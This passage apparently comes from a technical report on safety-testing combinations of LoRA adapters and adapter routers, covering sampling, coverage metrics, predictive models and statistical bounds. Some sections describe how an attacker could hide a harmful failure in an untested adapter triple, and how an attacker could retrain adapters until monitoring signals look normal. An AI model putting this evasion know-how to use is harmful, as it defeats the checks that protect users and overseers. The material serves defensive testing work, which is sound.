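A usage-weighted failure rate is the share of requests that use a configuration that fails the test. The tester can estimate it by drawing a random sample of requests from the server's logs, testing the configurations they used and calculating the share of sampled requests whose configuration failed. Each configuration needs only one test, even if it appears hundreds of times in the sample.

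This method yields few combinations if most requests don't use any. If 1.6 per cent of requests combine adapters, a tester would have to draw about 24,000 requests to get 384 that do. The tester can more efficiently draw 384 from the combined requests alone and multiply their failure rate by 1.6 per cent. If 12 of them fail, the failure rate among combined requests is about 3.1 per cent, which adds only 0.05 percentage points to the rate for all requests.

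In a usage-weighted sample of a given size, a combination's chance of being left out depends only on how often it is used. Suppose two pairs of adapters are faulty and every test that includes a faulty pair reveals its fault. One pair occurs in 10 per cent of combined requests and the other in one in 10,000. The table gives the chance that 384 tests find each fault.

| How the tester chooses 384 tests | Popular faulty pair | Rare faulty pair |
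|---|---|---|
| Covering design | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform sample of triples | 64% | 64% |
| Usage-weighted sample of combined requests | almost 100% | 4% |

If the service handles a million requests a day, 16,000 of them combine adapters, and users load the rare pair once or twice a day, or nearly 600 times a year. The usage-weighted sample can estimate the overall failure rate correctly and still miss a fault that hundreds of people will encounter.

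Operators can look for such gaps by calculating the coverage difference, which is the share of combinations in use that no test has included. If D is the set of t-way combinations that users have loaded and T is the set that the tests contain, the coverage difference is

(number of combinations in D but not in T) / (number of combinations in D)

Suppose users have loaded 300 different pairs, and the tests include 240 of them. The coverage difference is 60/300, or 20 per cent. Tested pairs that nobody uses don't affect it. If the 60 untested pairs account for only 2 per cent of combined requests, the usage-weighted difference is 2 per cent. The unweighted figure is better for deciding what to test next, and the weighted one is better for judging how much current traffic lacks test coverage.

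The result also depends on t. After the 384 tests of the covering design, the coverage difference for pairs is zero, whichever pairs users have loaded. But if users have loaded 500 different triples, chosen independently of the design, the tests will include only about 11 of them, so the coverage difference for triples is about 98 per cent.

Measuring coverage difference requires a record of what users load. A server operator can keep one, but the publisher of a downloadable adapter usually can't. JHipster's developers had data only from users who had agreed to share it.

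### Users who look for a failure

Past usage is a poor guide to what someone will do if they want a harmful answer and try combinations until one works. That person can still exploit a faulty pair that occurs in only one in 10,000 combined requests. If they post the pair on a forum and it rises to 5 per cent of combined requests, the failure rate across all combined requests increases 500-fold, although the adapters haven't changed. A usage-weighted estimate holds only while people keep choosing adapters as they did when the tester drew the sample.

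IPOG's repeatable output helps auditors, but it also helps someone planting a failure. An attacker who knows which 384 triples a covering design contains can build a failure that needs three adapters and put it in one of the other 16,912, where the tests will miss it. A secret random sample of 384 triples has a 2.2 per cent chance of including the attacker's triple, and twelve such samples, drawn afresh each month, have a 24 per cent chance.

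A covering design includes every pair of adapters no matter how the tester assigns them to its 48 positions. The tester can therefore shuffle the adapters in secret before each round, which produces new, unpredictable triples without losing any pairs. Alternatively, the tester can choose an assignment that includes as many popular triples as possible, which covers current use better but makes the tests easier to predict.

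## When a router chooses the adapters

In the systems discussed so far, someone picks the adapters before the prompt arrives. With a router, the operator fixes the base model, the pool of adapters and the router's settings. The router then selects adapters from the pool based on each prompt and sets how strongly each one applies. Two people using the same system can therefore run different weights.

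This changes what a test result means. If a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a fixed configuration, all 200 test the same weights. In a routed system, the router might spread those requests across 60 sets of adapters, or about three requests per set. The overall rate of harmful answers still describes how the system handles requests like these, but it is very weak evidence about any one set. Suppose one set answers every harmful request, and the router picks it for two of the 200. The system could still pass with those two harmful answers, because the 5 per cent limit used earlier allows ten.

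### Choosing by prompt, layer or token

The simplest routers choose once per prompt. LORAUTER, the task-matching router that Dhasade and colleagues published in January 2026, does most of its work in advance. It starts with a list of tasks, each with up to 200 labelled examples. For each task, it scores the adapters in the pool on these examples and keeps the best one. It drops weak adapters after a few examples and tests the stronger ones further, which cuts the evaluation by more than half. A separate model also converts some of each task's examples into vectors, and their average represents the task.

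LORAUTER converts each prompt into a vector too. A softmax turns its similarities to the three closest tasks into weights for their adapters, and the weights add up to 1. The output of each adapted matrix is then

h = Wx + w₁ΔW₁x + w₂ΔW₂x + w₃ΔW₃x

or the base model's output plus a weighted sum of the adapters' outputs. If the similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the temperature lowers the first weight to 0.51, so a record of the configuration has to include the temperature.

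The system in *LoRA on the Go* also chooses once per prompt but needs no list of tasks. It runs the prompt through the model once with every adapter attached (260 in the experiments) and measures each adapter's response near the end of the model. The adapters with the strongest or most sharply focused responses then produce the answer.

Other routers choose adapters separately in different parts of the model. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that makes 64 choices in Llama 2 7B, one for each of two weight matrices in each of the 32 layers. At each matrix, the router passes an average of the prompt's hidden vectors through every adapter. It compares the direction of each result with that adapter's typical direction on 20 sample texts, then runs the three adapters that match most closely for the whole prompt.

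Token-level routers choose adapters again for every token. For *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) built SafeMoE, a system for studying safety. Each layer of SafeMoE has its own small router, which uses the token's current hidden vector to score the adapters and runs the top two. Each choice affects the input to the next layer and so can affect the next choice. Every generated token also becomes input for later tokens. If the model samples its output at random, the same prompt can take different paths on different runs.

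### Hard and soft weights

The routers above use soft weights, which can take any value between 0 and 1. In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that soft weights cause a problem when the adapters were trained separately. Each adapter learned its task at full strength, so at a weight of 0.6 it makes a different change from the one its developer trained. Their router uses hard weights instead, picking exactly one adapter for each token and applying it at full strength.

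A hard choice gives no useful gradient for training the router. Molavi and colleagues therefore compute the model's output from the hard choice and the gradient from the underlying probabilities.

Hard weights make testing easier because there are finitely many paths, and two prompts that take the same path use exactly the same model weights. With soft weights, two prompts that select the same adapters will usually get slightly different coefficients. Molavi and colleagues found that soft mixtures often put most of the weight on a single adapter, so the difference may be small in practice. Testers should log the weights as well as the adapter names. If the weights are 0.97 and 0.03, a log of names alone will list two adapters without showing that one has nearly all the weight.

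### Counting the paths

Suppose a pool has eight adapters, and the router activates two at a time in a model with 32 layers. There are 28 possible pairs.

| When the router chooses | Possible selections, ignoring weights |
|---|---|
| Once per prompt | 28 |
| In each layer, once per prompt | 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶ |
| In each layer, for every token | about 2 × 10⁴⁶ per token |

The last router has about 10⁴⁶³¹ possible paths for an answer of 100 tokens. The router that D Souza and colleagues tested chooses three of 48 adapters at each of 64 matrices, which gives about 1.7 × 10²⁷¹ possible combinations for each prompt.

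Testers can't cover a meaningful share of these paths, so they have to count something coarser, such as combinations of a pair and a layer. With 28 pairs and 32 layers, there are only 896 of these. A single 100-token answer involves 3,200 selections, so a modest set of prompts could include every combination that the router uses regularly. Testing each combination would still miss failures that need particular pairs in two different layers. To cover those, a tester could treat each layer as a factor with 28 values and build a pairwise covering array, which would need at least 28 × 28 = 784 paths, but a router may never take those paths.

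### Three coverage targets

Someone testing a routed system can aim to cover every adapter the router ever selects, every combination that realistic prompts reach, or every combination that any possible prompt could reach. A small example shows how much these targets differ.

Suppose a router represents each prompt as a direction on a compass. Eight adapters, A to H, sit 45 degrees apart, starting with A at 0 degrees. The router selects the two adapters nearest to the prompt's direction, so a prompt at 20 degrees gets A and B. These two are always neighbours, so only eight of the 28 possible pairs can run. Suppose also that ordinary prompts point in every direction except those between H and A.

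| Coverage target | What the tests must include | Fewest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters ever selected | 8 adapters | 4 |
| Combinations reached by realistic prompts | 7 pairs | 7 |
| Combinations reachable by any prompt | 8 pairs | 8 |

Four prompts can cover all eight adapters by selecting the pairs A and B, C and D, E and F, and G and H. They would miss a failure that B and C cause together, even though ordinary users' prompts select that pair. Realistic prompts don't select H and A together, but an unusual prompt could.

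The first target is easy to check in a real system. Hashemzadeh and colleagues counted selections in a version of SafeMoE that picks one of 18 adapters for each token. Even the least used adapter accounted for 2.31 per cent of selections, so their prompts met the target. The count is no evidence about pairs of adapters, and the standard version has 153 pairs in every layer.

For the second target, the tester runs a sample of real prompts and logs which sets of adapters the router selects. The tester can then estimate the share of future prompts that will use a set not yet seen by dividing the number of sets that occurred exactly once by the number of prompts. This is known as the Good–Turing estimate. If 10,000 prompts produce 400 sets that occur only once, about 4 per cent of future prompts will use a new set. The estimate doesn't help with complete token-level paths, because nearly every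 path in the log would be unique and the estimate would approach 100 per cent.

The third target is the hardest to measure. On the compass, geometry rules out 20 pairs, but the vectors in real routers typically have hundreds of dimensions. If the vectors for 48 tasks are linearly independent, for any three tasks there is some direction closer to those three than to the other 45. Geometry alone therefore excludes none of the 17,296 triples. Some directions correspond to no text that someone could write, but nobody can list all possible texts to find out which. A tester can prove that a particular triple is reachable by finding a prompt that reaches it, but a failed search doesn't prove that the triple is unreachable.

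The router's design can still limit how many triples prompts can reach. Dhasade and colleagues also ran LORAUTER on 1,567 public adapters for Llama 2 7B, which form about 640 million triples. Because LORAUTER keeps one adapter for each of its 48 tasks, at most 48 of the adapters can run until the operator updates the list. Prompts can therefore reach at most 17,296 triples. This makes the router useful to testers as well as users, because it rules out more than 99.99 per cent of the triples without any safety tests.

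### Testing end to end or forcing the route

In an end-to-end test, the tester sends a prompt and lets the router choose the adapters. In a forced-route test, the tester overrides the router and specifies them. Forcing is much faster for rare combinations. If the router selects a set of adapters for one prompt in 10,000, a tester would need about two million prompts to observe that set 200 times, but only 200 prompts if the route is forced.

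However, forced routes may test combinations that no prompt reaches. In the compass example, forcing all 28 pairs includes the 20 impossible ones. If A and E fail together, no user of that system will encounter the failure, and a tester who counts it might reject a safe system. The result is still worth keeping, because a change to the router could make the pair reachable.

A forced test can also mislead when the router does use the adapter being tested. Hashemzadeh and colleagues compared two simplified versions of SafeMoE. One chose an adapter for each token and used it in every layer, and 84 per cent of its answers were safe. The other chose an adapter from the last token of the prompt and kept it for the whole response, and its answers became unsafe. Forcing one adapter for an entire response resembles the second version, so a tester who does this could fail a system that behaves much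 better with its own router.

When a router chooses adapters for each token, a recorded sequence of its choices fits the text that produced it. If the model writes something different during a replay, the recorded choices no longer match what the router would do. For these routers, end-to-end tests are better evidence of what users will encounter. Forced routes are better suited to testing routers that choose once per prompt, or to finding the cause of a failure that an end-to-end test has revealed.

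### How researchers evaluate routers

Researchers often compare a router with an oracle, which always uses the adapter trained for the prompt's task. Dhasade and colleagues tested a router called LORAUTER on 50 examples from each of 48 tasks and divided its score on each task by the oracle's. LORAUTER averaged 101.2 per cent of the oracle's score on Llama 2 7B and 98.8 per cent on the 13B version. This oracle isn't an upper limit, because it uses one adapter while LORAUTER combines three. A lead of 1.2 points is also too small to mean much with 50 examples per task.

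A harder test is to remove the adapter trained for the prompt's task. LORAUTER then reached 92.7 per cent on the 7B model if it still had examples of the task, and 88.4 per cent if it didn't. With the 1,567 public adapters in place of the original 48, the figures were 89.6 and 85.7 per cent. A drop of only about three points is impressive, since Dhasade and colleagues had no information about how the public adapters had been trained. But LORAUTER selects adapters only by their task scores, so it would select an adapter that is excellent at translation even if that adapter handled harmful requests poorly.

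D Souza and colleagues mixed 2,395 prompts from the same 48 tasks into one test set without telling the router which task each came from. On the 7B model, their router averaged 50.2 points and the oracle averaged 58.2. When they withheld each prompt's own adapter, the router's average fell to 47.7. They also tested the router on maths and programming tasks for which the pool had no adapter.

The router's performance relative to the oracle varied widely between types of task, which the averages don't show. The router scored 63 to the oracle's 53 on working out what pronouns refer to, but 47 to the oracle's 71 on one type of reading comprehension. A shortfall like that matters more for safety than a good average.

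D Souza and colleagues also provide evidence that mixed paths occur in practice. On a set of science questions, their router scored 70 on the 13B model, compared with 66 for the adapter trained on those questions. That adapter ranked first in many layers, but other adapters ranked first elsewhere. In a separate experiment on the 7B model, making all layers share one selection gave the lowest scores. Testing only whole-model merges of these adapters would therefore miss the configurations that make the router work well.

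To compare routers fairly, researchers need to give them the same adapters. In *Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same frozen pool of eight adapters and matched the amount of computing. They compared methods that train their own adapters separately, since a better score there could come from better adapters. With the same pool, average accuracy varied only slightly, from 76.0 per cent for a router that always used the same number of adapters to 78.1 per cent for their own router.

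Molavi and colleagues tested five subjects with little or no overlap, including maths and medicine. Their test shows whether a router can tell subjects apart, but it shows less about how the router handles prompts that combine them, such as a request to calculate a dose.

None of these four evaluations measures safety, and Saliencro and colleagues state that their router's guarantee doesn't cover safety. A router could match the oracle on every task and still send harmful requests to the least safe adapters in the pool, and none of the reported scores would show this.

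### When safety depends on the router

Hashemzadeh and colleagues did measure safety, using a deliberately extreme design. They trained each adapter only on harmful answers in one category, such as cybercrime. Then they froze the adapters and trained the routers on 800 safe but informative answers. GPT-4o judged whether each system's answers to harmful requests were safe.

| System | Safe answers |
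|---|---|
| Mistral 7B without adapters | 17.4% |
| Single adapters without the router, on average | 2.8% |
| Four adapters with the router | 86.5% |
| 18 adapters with the router | 90.8% |

The router affects the output only by choosing the adapters and their weights. Every adapted answer is therefore the base model's output plus a mixture of harmful adapters, yet most of the answers are safe. Someone who tested the adapters one at a time and added up their effects would have predicted a system even worse than the base model.

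A control experiment helps explain this. When the researchers replaced the four adapters with random ones and trained only the router, 80.5 per cent of answers were safe, but they scored only about 1 out of 10 for informativeness. Apparently, the router can steer the model away from harmful answers with almost any adapters, while the trained adapters make the answers informative. Some of the control's answers may have counted as safe only because they were irrelevant. Irrelevance doesn't explain the full system's safety result, because its safe answers scored about 8 out of 10 for informativeness.

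The safety result therefore applies to the adapters and the router together. For the same adapters on a server that only swaps them, the relevant figure is 2.8 per cent. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and withheld the adapters from release because of it. Most pools contain no adapters trained to be harmful, so the gap would normally be much smaller. Even so, an operator who has only end-to-end results should also test the adapters without the router if users can download them.

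### Why a new adapter can change old results

When users choose adapters themselves, adding an adapter creates new configurations and leaves the old ones unchanged. When a router chooses, adding an adapter can also change how the system handles old prompts.

Suppose the operator of the compass system adds a ninth adapter, I, halfway between A and B. Prompts between A and B used to get both, but now get I and whichever of the two is closer. Some prompts just outside that range also switch to I. The new adapter changes the pair for prompts across 67.5 of the 360 degrees, or about 19 per cent of prompts if they are evenly spread. The router can no longer choose A and B together, a pair the tester had already checked, and can now choose two untested pairs.

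The weights can change even when an adapter keeps its place. In the earlier softmax example, the three similarities were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the operator adds a task with its own adapter and the prompt's similarity to it is 0.75, the third adapter drops out and the first one's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The prompt and its best-matching adapter haven't changed, but the earlier test used different weights.

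The router determines how many prompts a new adapter could affect. In LORAUTER, an adapter added without a new task affects prompts only if it becomes the best for an existing task. Otherwise, all the old results remain valid. The *LoRA on the Go* system attaches all the adapters during the pass that measures their responses, so a new one could alter the scores of the others. D Souza and colleagues note that trained routers usually need retraining when the pool changes. Retraining could change the route of any prompt.

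Saliencro and colleagues measured how enlarging the pool of adapters affects a router's error limits. Their router chooses adapters one at a time and calculates an upper limit on the remaining error at each step. The limits held in 95.4 per cent of cases with the original pool, and in about 90 per cent after the researchers added adapters without recalibrating the router. The router still worked, but its limits were less reliable than the calibration suggested.

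If the router chooses adapters before the model starts writing, the tester doesn't always have to repeat every test. The tester can rerun only the selection step on the old prompts and compare the adapters and weights with the earlier log. D Souza and colleagues' router takes about 0.29 seconds to examine 48 adapters, so checking 200 prompts would take about a minute. In the compass example, about 38 of 200 evenly spread prompts would need a new test, and the other 162 would run exactly the same weights as before. With a token-level router, the tester has to generate the answers again, because the router's later choices depend on the text the model writes.

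## Predicting combinations that were not tested

With coverage or sampling, a tester learns about a configuration only by running it. With prediction, the tester runs some configurations, fits a statistical model to their results and uses it to estimate the results of the rest. These estimates can be wrong, so the tester also has to measure their error. This is usually done by running extra configurations, called held-out configurations, that are not used to fit the model, and comparing their results with the model's estimates.

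A good result on held-out configurations doesn't rule out bad mistakes on others. Suppose a tester holds out 300 random triples from a pool of 48 adapters, and the model correctly predicts whether each one passes. At 95 per cent confidence, its error rate across all 17,296 possible triples could still be as high as 1 per cent, or roughly 170 wrong predictions.

### Adding up single and pair effects

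The simplest useful model starts with the base model's rate, then adds an effect for each active adapter and an interaction for each active pair. The invented harmful-compliance rates below, in per cent, show how it works for three adapters.

| Adapters loaded | Measured rate | Term in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | base rate: 2 |
| A | 3 | A: +1 |
| B | 4 | B: +2 |
| C | 3 | C: +1 |
| A and B | 7 | A with B: +2 |
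| A and C | 4 | A with C: 0 |
| B and C | 5 | B with C: 0 |

The prediction for all three together is 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8 per cent. If the tester measures 15 per cent, a three-way effect accounts for the other 7 points.

For the pool of 48, the model has 48 single effects and 1,128 pair effects, plus the base rate. A tester can calculate all of them from 1,177 tests, or 235,400 responses at 200 prompts each. The model then predicts the result for every triple, whereas testing them all would take about 3.5 million responses.

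These predictions are noisy because each one combines seven measurements. If each measurement uses separate prompts, the predicted 8 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Testing the triple directly gives a margin of less than 4 points. The model is therefore more useful for choosing which triples to test than for approving one whose predicted rate is near the limit.

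### Learning from fewer tests

Fitting a model with 1,177 unknown terms normally takes at least 1,177 tests. Fewer can be enough if most of the terms are zero or close to it, an assumption known as sparsity. Software engineers rely on this assumption to predict how fast a program will run with different options.

*Performance-Influence Models for Highly Configurable Systems* (Siegmund, Grebhahn and colleagues, 2015) models performance as a sum of the effects of single options and their interactions. In its database example, encryption adds 20 seconds and compression adds 15, but using both adds only 25 because compressed data are quicker to encrypt. The algorithm starts with an empty model and repeatedly adds the term that most reduces the error. It considers interactions only among options that already contribute to the model. This works if few interactions matter and those among many options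 build on those among fewer, as the researchers had found in earlier work on software. With adapters, the same shortcut could miss a pair that fails together if neither adapter has a measurable effect alone.

The researchers tested six real programs, one of which had about 10³¹ configurations. For each program, at least one of their models had an average error below 19 per cent. In a separate experiment with formulas they wrote themselves, one model's average error was 1 per cent even though it lacked three to five of the true terms.

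A low average error can hide a missing term because each term affects few configurations. In the free-choice system with 48 adapters, a given pair occurs in 47 of the 18,473 configurations. If that pair raises harmful compliance by 50 points and the predictive model leaves out this effect, the average error increases by only 0.13 points. Better fitting won't help if the pair was never tested. As *Predicting Performance of Software Configurations* (2019) points out, a model can't accurately predict interactions that are missing from its training data.

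*Performance Prediction of Configurable Software Systems by Fourier Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2015) makes a different sparsity assumption that allows interactions of any size. It writes a program's performance as a weighted sum of patterns, one for each subset of the program's options. A pattern is +1 if an even number of the options in its subset are on and −1 if an odd number are. A program with n on/off options has 2ⁿ patterns, and the method assumes that a few of them account for nearly all the weight.

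The algorithm estimates every weight from a random sample of configurations and discards the small ones. It then measures the average squared error on a fresh sample. If the error is too high, it allows more patterns and repeats the process with more tests. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of options, but it is high even when there are few options. For the five real programs in the study, which had between 180 and 2,560 valid configurations, the method would have needed more tests than there were configurations.

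Zhang and colleagues therefore built four larger systems, each by adding together the running times of two programs. Testing between 2 and 44 per cent of the configurations kept the prediction errors within the chosen limits. But the two programs in each system couldn't interact, which made the running times easier to predict than those of a real system of that size.

### From pairs of changes to triples

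*TestifAI* describes a similar approach for neural networks, but it combines changes to the input instead of adapters. For example, an image's brightness, zoom and blur might each be changed at one of five levels of severity or left alone. Of the 216 combinations, 91 use at most two changes and 125 use all three. The tester runs the 91 and uses the results to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the results of the other 125.

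If the changes acted independently, the tester could multiply the success rates for each change. A model that stays correct on 90, 80 and 70 per cent of inputs under three separate changes would stay correct on 50.4 per cent under all three. The random forest doesn't need this assumption, because it can learn from the pairs how the changes interact.

The researchers checked the predictions by running all the combinations for four image tasks and one language task. Over 90 per cent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, although this figure includes the combinations used for training. The aggregate error was below 7 per cent. A harder check used only combinations with all three changes at severity 3 or above, and the random forest had seen none of these. The largest error in average accuracy in this check was 10.9 percentage points.

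These are good results for accuracy, but an error of 10 points is twice the 5 per cent limit on harmful compliance. Adapters are also harder to predict because they have no natural order, so results for the sixteenth and eighteenth adapters in a pool don't help to predict the seventeenth in the way that results at severities 2 and 4 help to predict severity 3. The researchers warn that their estimates may be wrong if three changes interact in a way that tests of pairs don't reveal. Their predictions improved when they added a modest number of three-change tests to the training data, and someone testing adapters could add tests of triples in the same way.

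### Forecasting which merges will break

Some predictors need no test of the merged model because they use only the weights. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, calculate how much the models in a merge disagree about each weight. They take the variance of the models' changes to that weight, average it over the weights they merge, and call the result I. For K models whose average change is added with coefficient c, the score is

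c√(I/K)

Suppose one model raises a weight by 0.003 and another lowers it by 0.001. The variance of these two changes is 0.000004. If every weight were like this, merging the two models with a coefficient of one half would give a score of about 0.0007. Lee and colleagues predict that a merge will be destructive if its score is above 0.0019.

Of the 22 merges studied, seven badly damaged the model and 15 were harmless. The score exceeded the threshold for five of the seven harmful merges and none of the harmless ones. For a fairer test, the researchers fixed the threshold using nine merges, then predicted the outcomes of 14 others before evaluating them, and 12 of those predictions were correct.

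Both mistakes were destructive merges that the score had rated harmless. Nine of the 14 merges were harmless, so always guessing "harmless" would have been right nine times. The score improved on that baseline by identifying three of the five destructive merges without flagging any harmless ones.

In one of the missed cases, a merge of two related coding models, the average benchmark score fell from 68.1 for the base model to 39.3, probably because both models had changed a lot in the same direction. Variance measures only how the changes differ, so it misses even a large change that the models share. A score based on the total size of the changes would have separated all 22 merges correctly. Lee and colleagues compared that score with outcomes they already knew, so it still needs a test on new merges.

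The threshold may also not suit adapters, since the main experiments merged whole fine-tuned models. To imitate adapters, Lee and colleagues reduced each model's weight changes to low rank. One merge had lowered the average score from 68.0 to 49.5 before this reduction. At rank 8, the same merge lowered it only to 65.1. They also say that their screen covers capabilities and that merged models need separate safety tests.

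*Will it Merge?* studies whether some adapters perform better after merging than others. It defines an adapter's mergeability as its average performance on its own task after merges with random sets of other adapters. The researchers trained 639 adapters that each corrected one factual error in a small Llama model. The size of an adapter's weight changes was almost unrelated to its mergeability, with a rank correlation of 0.10. In a second collection of 81 adapters, however, the least mergeable group had noticeably larger weight changes.

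An adapter's mergeability seems to depend mainly on the adapter itself. Adapters that had survived every earlier merge kept nearly the same accuracy whether their partners were robust or fragile. If this holds generally, a tester could describe a pool of 48 adapters with 48 scores instead of 1,128 pair results. But each score would be an average over random partners, which can hide one bad partner. In merges of two, an adapter that works with 46 of its 47 possible partners would still score about 98 per cent. The score also measures only whether an adapter keeps its own skill, not whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests.

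### Screening single adapters for harm

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested a predictor of safety. The method breaks an adapter's weight change BA into separate directions, each with a strength. It measures how strong the directions are, how evenly the strength is spread and how closely the main directions match those of healthy adapters. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a score for how far the adapter has drifted from healthy training.

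Paul trained adapters for a 3B Llama model. On average, the ten healthy adapters answered 11.2 per cent of harmful requests, the eight trained to prefer harmful answers answered 26.6 per cent, and the six trained to prefer unhelpful answers answered 15.3 per cent. Across these 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the drift score and harmful compliance was 0.72.

That correlation comes mostly from the gap between healthy and altered adapters. Healthy adapters scored close to 0 and altered ones close to 1, even those trained to be unhelpful, which were only slightly more harmful than the healthy ones. A high score is therefore better evidence of unusual training than of a particular level of harm.

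The screen failed on adapters that Paul built by inserting directions straight into the weights instead of training them. The classifier rated every one of these healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences. The untrained adapters produced only incoherent text, so the classifier didn't miss a working attack. Still, an operator couldn't rely on the screen for adapters whose training method is unknown, which includes most public ones.

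Even a perfect screen for single adapters would miss pairs like Ding's, which are harmful only together. Paul tested neither combinations nor single adapters trained for two harmful aims at once. The other predictors estimate speed, accuracy or retained skill. None of these studies predicted the harmful-compliance rate of an untested combination of adapters.

### Letting early results choose the next test

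In adaptive search, the tester uses early results to decide what to run next. Siegmund and colleagues did this for a compiler with 60 options, where testing all pairs would have taken over 160,000 measurements. They tested the options separately first, then paired only those that had some effect. This makes sense for speed, but it would again skip testing a pair of adapters that are each harmless alone.

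Successive halving starts with a short test of every candidate, keeps the worse-behaved half and doubles the number of prompts per candidate for the next round. For the 1,128 pairs in the pool of 48, a tester might begin with 10 prompts per pair. After five rounds, the last 70 pairs have received 310 prompts each, and the search has used about 56,000 responses, compared with 225,600 for testing every pair on 200 prompts.

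Successive halving assumes that bad pairs do badly in early tests, so it is much better at finding severe failures than borderline ones. A pair that answers half of all harmful requests has only a one in 1,000 chance of answering none of the first ten. But if a pair's true rate is 6 per cent and every other pair's is 3 per cent, the first round will discard it more than a third of the time.

In group testing, the tester loads many adapters together and investigates further only if the group fails. Suppose a server allows 16 active adapters, and a test of all 16 fails because of one faulty pair. The tester can put the adapters in a fixed order and look for the shortest run from the start that fails. The last adapter in that run belongs to the faulty pair. A second search, with that adapter always loaded, finds its partner. Each search needs at most four tests, so eight more tests are enough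 to identify the faulty pair among the 120 possible pairs. Testing each half of the group separately may not find the pair, because the two adapters can be in different halves, and then both halves pass.

Group testing works only if the verdicts are reliable and extra adapters never mask a failure. It saves few tests if failures are common, because most groups then fail. Averaging more adapters also weakens the interaction between each pair. If the weight changes are small, averaging 16 adapters instead of two reduces that interaction to about 1/64 of its previous size, so the group may pass even though it contains a dangerous pair.

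Bayesian optimisation uses a model that estimates the result of each untested configuration and how uncertain that estimate is. The tester runs a configuration whose predicted result is bad or very uncertain, updates the model and chooses again. The method assumes that similar configurations behave similarly. If adapters A, B and C together have an unusually high rate, for example, the next configuration might come from the 135 triples that share exactly two of them. The method works well when harm builds up gradually, because each step can lead to a slightly worse configuration.

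Finding a bad combination is easier than showing that none exists. One failure that recurs on repeated testing, so that chance is ruled out, is enough to show that a bad combination exists, however the tester chose it. If a search finds no failures, any untested combination could still be bad, unless the tester can justify an assumption about how much results can differ between combinations. The tester also can't use the passes to estimate a failure rate, because the tests aren't a random sample.

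### When failures are isolated

Suppose one triple from the pool of 48 answers half of all harmful requests, while every other configuration answers 3 per cent of them. The single and pair effects are all zero, so the additive model predicts 3 per cent for this triple too. A random set of 300 held-out triples has a 1.7 per cent chance of including it.

Fourier learning also fails here. With 20 on/off options, there are 1,048,576 configurations. A single failure among them spreads its weight equally over all 1,048,576 patterns, so the weights are not sparse at all. The algorithm would discard these tiny weights and predict no failures. Its error check would almost certainly pass, since the model is wrong about only one configuration in a million. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that when a system's results have no structure, you can infer practically nothing about one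 result from another.

Bayesian optimisation can't use the results from other triples to locate the bad one either. On average, it would have to test about half the triples to find it, the same as a search in random order. At 200 prompts per triple, that means about 1.7 million responses.

Short tests still help, because they don't depend on similarities between configurations. The tester could run all 17,296 triples on ten prompts each and retest any that give at least two harmful answers. The bad triple has a 99 per cent chance of being retested. About 600 harmless triples would be retested too, and using 200 prompts for each retest brings the total to roughly 290,000 responses, about 8 per cent of the number needed to test every triple in full. But this method requires running every triple, and in a pool of 10,000 adapters even one prompt per triple would take 167 billion responses.

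Accidental failures are probably less isolated than this, since small changes to a model's weights usually change its behaviour gradually. A tester may be able to find signs of them by measuring something finer than the number of harmful answers, such as the probability the model gives to the first words of a refusal. That probability could fall noticeably even in a pair of adapters that still answers no harmful requests. An attacker who knows about this measurement can check it too, and keep retraining the adapters until every pair looks normal.

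## Whether the worst combination can be bounded

An operator whose tests all pass might conclude that few configurations fail, that users will rarely load a failing one, or that none fail. Only the last is a worst-case bound, a limit on how badly the worst configuration behaves. It implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. If one configuration out of 18,473 fails, the share of failures is tiny, but users will keep running into it if it is the most popular one. If half of all configurations fail, users may never notice if they load only the other half.

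Even a worst-case bound doesn't rule out harmful answers. Under the limit used so far, a configuration may answer up to 5 per cent of harmful requests. One that answers 3 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of giving at least one harmful answer to someone who makes 100 independent attempts.

### What a clean random sample rules out

Suppose a share p of all configurations fails, and a tester draws n of them at random. Each draw misses the failures with probability 1 − p, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest share that remains plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent:

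(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n random tests with no failures, the share of failures is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

After 300 tests with no failures, the share of bad configurations is below 1 per cent. The free-choice system has 18,473 configurations, so about 185 could still be bad. If exactly one is bad, 384 random tests have a 2 per cent chance of including it, and reaching a 95 per cent chance would take about 17,550 tests.

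The rule also works for requests. If 300 requests drawn at random from the logs all used passing configurations, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of requests use a failing one. On a service with a million requests a day, that could still be nearly 10,000 a day. To be equally confident that the expected number of such requests next year is below one, the tester needs a clean sample three times as large as next year's traffic.

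Aircraft engineers have run into this limit. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails, which is over a million years of testing on one computer or 114 years on 10,000.

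Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But testing the versions separately can't establish that their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Engineers therefore have to measure the chance of a joint failure directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Testing adapters one at a time can't establish that their failures are independent either.

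Later writers on software reliability reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with statistical tests.

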